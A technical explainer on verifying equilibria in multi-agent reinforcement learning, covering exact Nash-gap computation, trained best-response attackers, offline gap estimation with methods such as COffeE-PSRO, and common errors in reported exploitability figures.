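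Combining records from several equilibria can improve coverage too. In the grid experiment, cloning had a smaller gap when the records came from a mixture of equilibria. Combining records is safe in two-player zero-sum games if each equilibrium holds from every state, because averaging optimal strategies gives another optimal strategy. It can fail in general-sum games such as Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach in half the records and Stravinsky in the other half, the clones randomise independently and are no longer at an equilibrium.

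## Checking a computed or learned equilibrium

The guarantees for self-play, pessimistic learning and cloning depend on assumptions that can fail without any visible sign. Someone with a full model of the game doesn't have to rely on these guarantees, because they can easily compute the Nash gap of a finished policy profile.

### The exact test

For Markov policies, the test has three steps.

1. Find each player's value from every state under the profile. This means solving a system with one linear equation per state.
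2. For each player in turn, fix the other players' policies and solve the Markov decision process that remains.
3. Subtract the values in step 1 from those in step 2 and report the largest gain.

Take the two-state game of Zinkevich and colleagues, with its discount factor of 3/4. Player 1 controls state 1 and player 2 controls state 2, and each can keep the game in that state or send it to the other one. Suppose a program proposes that both players choose evenly at random. Player 1's values then satisfy

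$$V(1) = \tfrac12\big(1 + \tfrac34 V(1)\big) + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 V(2), \qquad V(2) = \tfrac12\big(3 + \tfrac34 V(2)\big) + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 V(1),$$

which gives 3.5 and 4.5. If player 2 goes on randomising, player 1's best response is always to keep, which is worth 4 from state 1. Player 2's best response is also to keep.

| | Player 1, from state 1 | Player 1, from state 2 | Player 2, from state 1 | Player 2, from state 2 |
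|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed profile | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Best response | 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Gain | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The gap is 0.5 if the condition must hold from every state, and 0.4 if play is equally likely to start in either one.

A quicker calculation gives an upper bound on the gain from changing policy. If player 1 keeps once in state 1 and then returns to the proposed policy, the value is 1 + ¾ · 3.5 = 3.625, a gain of 0.125. No single change in any other state gains more, so no change of policy can gain more than 0.125/(1 − ¾) = 0.5, and in this game the best change gains exactly that much.

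Checking an equilibrium is easy because the other players' strategies stay fixed while one player looks for an improvement. During the search for an equilibrium, every improvement changes the problem the other players face, which makes finding one hard. In this example, if both players switched to their best responses, both would keep, and player 1 could then gain 5 by sending instead.

A profile with a small gap can be far from every exact equilibrium. Suppose two players can each help the other, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.01 and raises the other player's by 1. In the only equilibrium, neither helps and both get 0. If both always help, each gets 0.99 and could gain only 0.01 by stopping. This profile has a gap of 0.01, but it differs from the equilibrium in every action and by 0.99 in each player's payoff. In two-player zero-sum games, a small gap guarantees each player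 nearly the value of the game, although the policies may still be far from any exact equilibrium.

### Training an attacker

The exact test has to go through the whole game, which is impossible for chess or full-scale poker. But it is feasible more often than one would guess from how rarely it appears in published work. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote exact tests for five games with millions of decision points. The tests take less than two minutes on ordinary hardware, while the training runs they evaluated took over 345,000 CPU hours. Players in these games see only part of the state, but the test works on the same principle.

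For larger games, researchers freeze the policy and train a new agent, the attacker, to beat it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) does this with a combination of search and reinforcement learning. A true best response earns at least as much as any attacker, so the attacker's gain is a lower bound on what a player could gain by deviating. A successful attack therefore proves that the policy is not an equilibrium, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is, because the attacker may be weak. Ding trained attackers with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and they eventually beat the policies from every method he compared.

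Timbers and colleagues measured how much of a player's weakness an attacker can miss by testing attackers on simple poker players whose true weakness is known. Against a player who always calls, their attacker found 69% of the weakness, while an older method with built-in poker knowledge found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, their attacker found 99% and the older method found 65%. The larger result was within about 1% of the true value in both cases, so it helps to use different kinds of attackers.

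In chess, the attacker beat an early version of a program but failed against later ones, probably because it never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. The program still had weaknesses, since it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

Matches between trained agents are even less informative. Timbers and colleagues' Go program won every game against two established programs, yet an attacker learned to beat it by steering it into final positions that the computer's scoring rules counted as losses. In Leduc poker, a very small poker game, they also matched a nearly exact equilibrium policy against a learned agent that was easier to exploit than random play. The equilibrium policy won only about 30% of what a best response would have won, because it is designed to protect a player from losses, not to exploit the opponent's mistakes.

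Papers differ in how many attackers they train and for how long. *NashPG* (2025) trains one new PPO attacker for 10,000 updates at each checkpoint. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten attackers per player for 3,000 steps each and evaluates every attacker over 100,000 games.

*NashDreamer* warns that results from different attacker training budgets are not comparable. A paper whose attackers were trained for half as long may report a smaller gap for the same policy. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, also describes its figures as lower bounds.

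Sampling error can also turn a lower bound into an overestimate. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the standard error of the average payoff is at most about 0.003 over 100,000 games and 0.03 over 1,000. With only 1,000 games each, the best of ten attackers may rank first by chance, so its reported score should come from a fresh set of games.

### When there is only a dataset

With a fixed dataset, nobody can train an attacker in the real game, and the records may not contain the deviations that matter. The earlier dataset, which contains only $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$, always with a payoff of 0.5, fits both $M_1$ and $M_2$. The profile $(a_1,b_1)$ has a gap of 0 in $M_1$ and 1 in $M_2$, so the records do not narrow down its gap at all. Setting some records aside for testing would not help, since they come from the same players and lack the same deviations.

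In zero-sum games, the difference between the upper and lower values from pessimistic learning bounds the gap if the error margins are valid, with no assumption about coverage. The same calculation can check a policy pair from any other source. Min chooses the reply to Max's fixed policy that gives the lowest value in the lower table, and Max chooses the reply to Min's fixed policy that gives the highest value in the upper table. For $(a_1,b_1)$ and the dataset above, the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1, so the gap is at most 1, which is the gap the pair would have in $M_2$.

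A large bound may reflect missing data rather than a bad policy. One can show that a policy is bad by subtracting an upper estimate of its payoff from a lower estimate of the payoff from a deviation. In the dataset for $M_1$ that lacked only $(a_2,b_2)$, the lower estimate for $(a_1,b_1)$ was 0.49 and the upper estimate for $(a_2,b_1)$ was 0.05, so at $(a_2,b_1)$ Max can gain at least 0.44 by switching to $a_1$. If neither bound shows whether a policy is good or bad, more data is needed.

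For general-sum games, Zhang and colleagues' estimated gap serves the same purpose, but it covers only deviations within a chosen class of policies. If the true best response is outside that class, the real gap may be larger than the bound.

Abe and Kaneko (2020), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, estimate the gap directly from logs. For each possible attacker, they predict the payoff with a fitted model and then correct the prediction with records, weighted by how much likelier the recorded actions are under the policies being tested. The largest corrected payoff for each player enters the estimate. The method requires the logging players to have sometimes chosen every action that the tested policies use. If each step can multiply a record's weight by up to 4, a ten-step episode can have a weight of about a million, and a few episodes may then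 decide the result. (One of their two estimators reduces this problem by weighting states and actions instead of whole episodes.)

Their estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because restricting the attackers to a chosen class makes it too low, while picking the attacker with the highest estimate tends to make it too high.

A learned model makes it possible to compute the gap exactly again, but only in the model, not in the true game. An equilibrium of the model has a gap of zero there, however inaccurate the model is. *NashDreamer* gives an example from Leduc poker, where even a tuned version of its learned model sometimes dealt both players the same card. With the default settings, the model reproduced the deal less accurately, and the resulting policies were easier to exploit than those learned without a model. The researchers could see this because they computed every gap for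 Leduc in the true game.

### Choosing among candidates when none can be verified

In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) look for the candidate most likely to have a small gap, without trying to prove that it does. Their method, COffeE-PSRO, builds on policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that normally requires a simulator.

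1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
2. Simulate every combination of the stored policies and put the average payoffs in a table. The table is a matrix game in which each action is a whole policy.
3. Choose a mixture of the stored policies, for example an approximate equilibrium of the table.
4. For each player, train a best response to the others' mixture with deep reinforcement learning. Add it to the stored policies and return to step 2.

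COffeE-PSRO replaces the simulator with four neural networks trained on the dataset. Where the records are informative, the networks should make similar predictions, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. For state $s$ and action $a$ it is

$$\rho(s,a) = \max_{j,k} \sum_i \big| R_i^j(s,a) - R_i^k(s,a) \big| ,$$

where $R_i^j$ is network $j$'s prediction of player $i$'s reward.

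This disagreement affects training in two ways. First, a new policy maximises predicted reward minus $\lambda\rho$, which keeps it close to familiar situations. Second, in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training episodes, the opponent acts at random and the new policy only tries to keep $\rho$ small. This favours policies that keep play in familiar situations even when the opponent deviates, an idea taken from unilateral coverage. The fraction $\alpha$ falls to zero over the first ten rounds.

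The choice of mixture is also cautious. A procedure called R2D uses the highest payoff that any network predicts for a deviation and the lowest that any predicts for current play. It gives a policy more weight if the most a player might gain by switching to it exceeds the most the player might then regret. The method does not calculate the probability that the gap is small, so the ranking is reliable only to the extent that disagreement among the networks reveals their errors.

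Nguyen and Wellman tested it on a bargaining game. Two players take turns proposing how to divide five to seven items, and each knows only their own valuation. If they do not agree within ten turns, both get nothing. The datasets contained 500, 1,000 or 2,000 games, played either at random or by a mixture of five approximate equilibria from ordinary PSRO.

The table compares COffeE-PSRO with two versions of Offline Equilibrium Finding (OEF). OEF runs PSRO on the learned networks without a penalty for disagreement, and OEF-BC also mixes the resulting policies with a clone of the recorded players. Each result is the sum of both players' possible gains in the true game, averaged over ten trials of 40 rounds. The baselines used a standard solver during training, and all three methods used R2D to choose the final mixture.

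| Dataset | COffeE-PSRO with R2D | OEF | OEF-BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 games, equilibrium play | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 games, equilibrium play | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 2,000 games, equilibrium play | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.82 |
| 500 games, random play | 3.98 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
| 1,000 games, random play | 2.12 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| 2,000 games, random play | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.65 |

On datasets of random play, COffeE-PSRO's advantage over OEF was statistically significant at the 5% level for all three dataset sizes. None of the differences between the two methods was significant on datasets of equilibrium play. With only 500 random games, the simple clone mixture did slightly better, perhaps because the networks had too little data to show where they were unreliable.

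These figures are lower bounds, since Nguyen and Wellman found the gains by training attackers. They also chose $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ by measuring gains in the true game, which a user with only a dataset could not do. On 1,000 random games, the nine settings they tried with R2D gave results from 2.12 to 3.75, and the three with the largest $\lambda$ did worse than OEF with the same solver, which gave 3.25.

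Disagreement between the networks tended to be larger where their payoff predictions were worse. But stronger penalties, which made the predictions more accurate, did not always reduce the players' possible gains. If the penalties are too strong, the search avoids valuable but unfamiliar policies.

### Common errors in reported gaps

Several mistakes can make a policy profile look much closer to equilibrium than it is.

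- Testing only against weak opponents. Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs*, evaluated pursuers who try to catch an evader on a map. Against evaders who took a shortest route to an exit, two learned policies scored 0.97 and 0.98 on the Scotland Yard map. Against the worst possible route they scored 0.05 and 0.00. Even the worst fixed route can be too weak a test, because the evader cannot react. On a grid map, one of the paper's own methods scored 0.46 against the worst route but 0.07 against an evader who planned ahead at every step. The error shows when scores collapse against an attacker trained on the policy in question.

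- Averaging policies state by state when the guarantee is for a mixture. Suppose one policy goes left and then plays well, but would play badly on the right, and another does the reverse. Good play earns 1 and bad play earns 0. Picking one of the two at random before each game always earns 1. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy that plays badly half the time and earns only 0.5. As Rudolph and colleagues point out, the average in fictitious play, a classic learning method, means drawing one policy per game. The error shows when the exported policy has a much larger gap than the mixture had. In the test of a mixture, a deviating player may learn from the others' actions which policies they drew, so the game's state alone is no longer enough to describe the deviator's problem.

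- Combining parts of different equilibria. In a general-sum game such as Bach or Stravinsky, the result may not be an equilibrium. To detect this, pair each player's policy from one training run with the other player's policy from another run. In a two-player zero-sum game the gaps stay small, but in a general-sum game they may jump. A related problem probably hurt OEF-BC in the bargaining experiment, where cloning a mixture of five equilibria gave the worst results on all three equilibrium datasets.

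- Presenting an average over starting states as a guarantee for every state. The average can hide large gains in states where play rarely or never starts. The error shows when the test starts play in each state separately.

- Comparing numbers on different scales. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half the sum of the two players' gains, while Abe and Kaneko use the whole sum. The same pair of policies can therefore have an exploitability of 0.1 in one paper and 0.2 in the other. In discounted games, papers may also differ in whether they include the factor $1-\gamma$.
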